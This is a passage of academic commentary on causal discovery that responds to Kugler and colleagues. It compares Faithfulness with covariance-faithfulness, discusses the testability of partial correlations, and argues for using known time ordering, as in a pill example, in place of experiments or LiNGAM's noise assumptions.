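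Kugler and colleagues are right that convention guides many of these choices, but there is a reason to prefer Faithfulness to covariance-faithfulness. Replacing a variable with its logarithm can change which correlations are zero without changing which variables are independent, so covariance-faithfulness, unlike Faithfulness, can hold or fail depending on the scale used to record the data. However, partial correlations are much easier to test than conditional independence, because every usable test of conditional independence for continuous data has to assume something about the shape of the distribution.

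Their criticism is stronger where researchers ignore information available to them. Kugler and colleagues point out that many studies record variables at known times, and that discovering causes without this information may be the more contrived task. In the pill example, knowing the order of events is enough to find the direct edge, without an experiment or LiNGAM's assumptions about noise.
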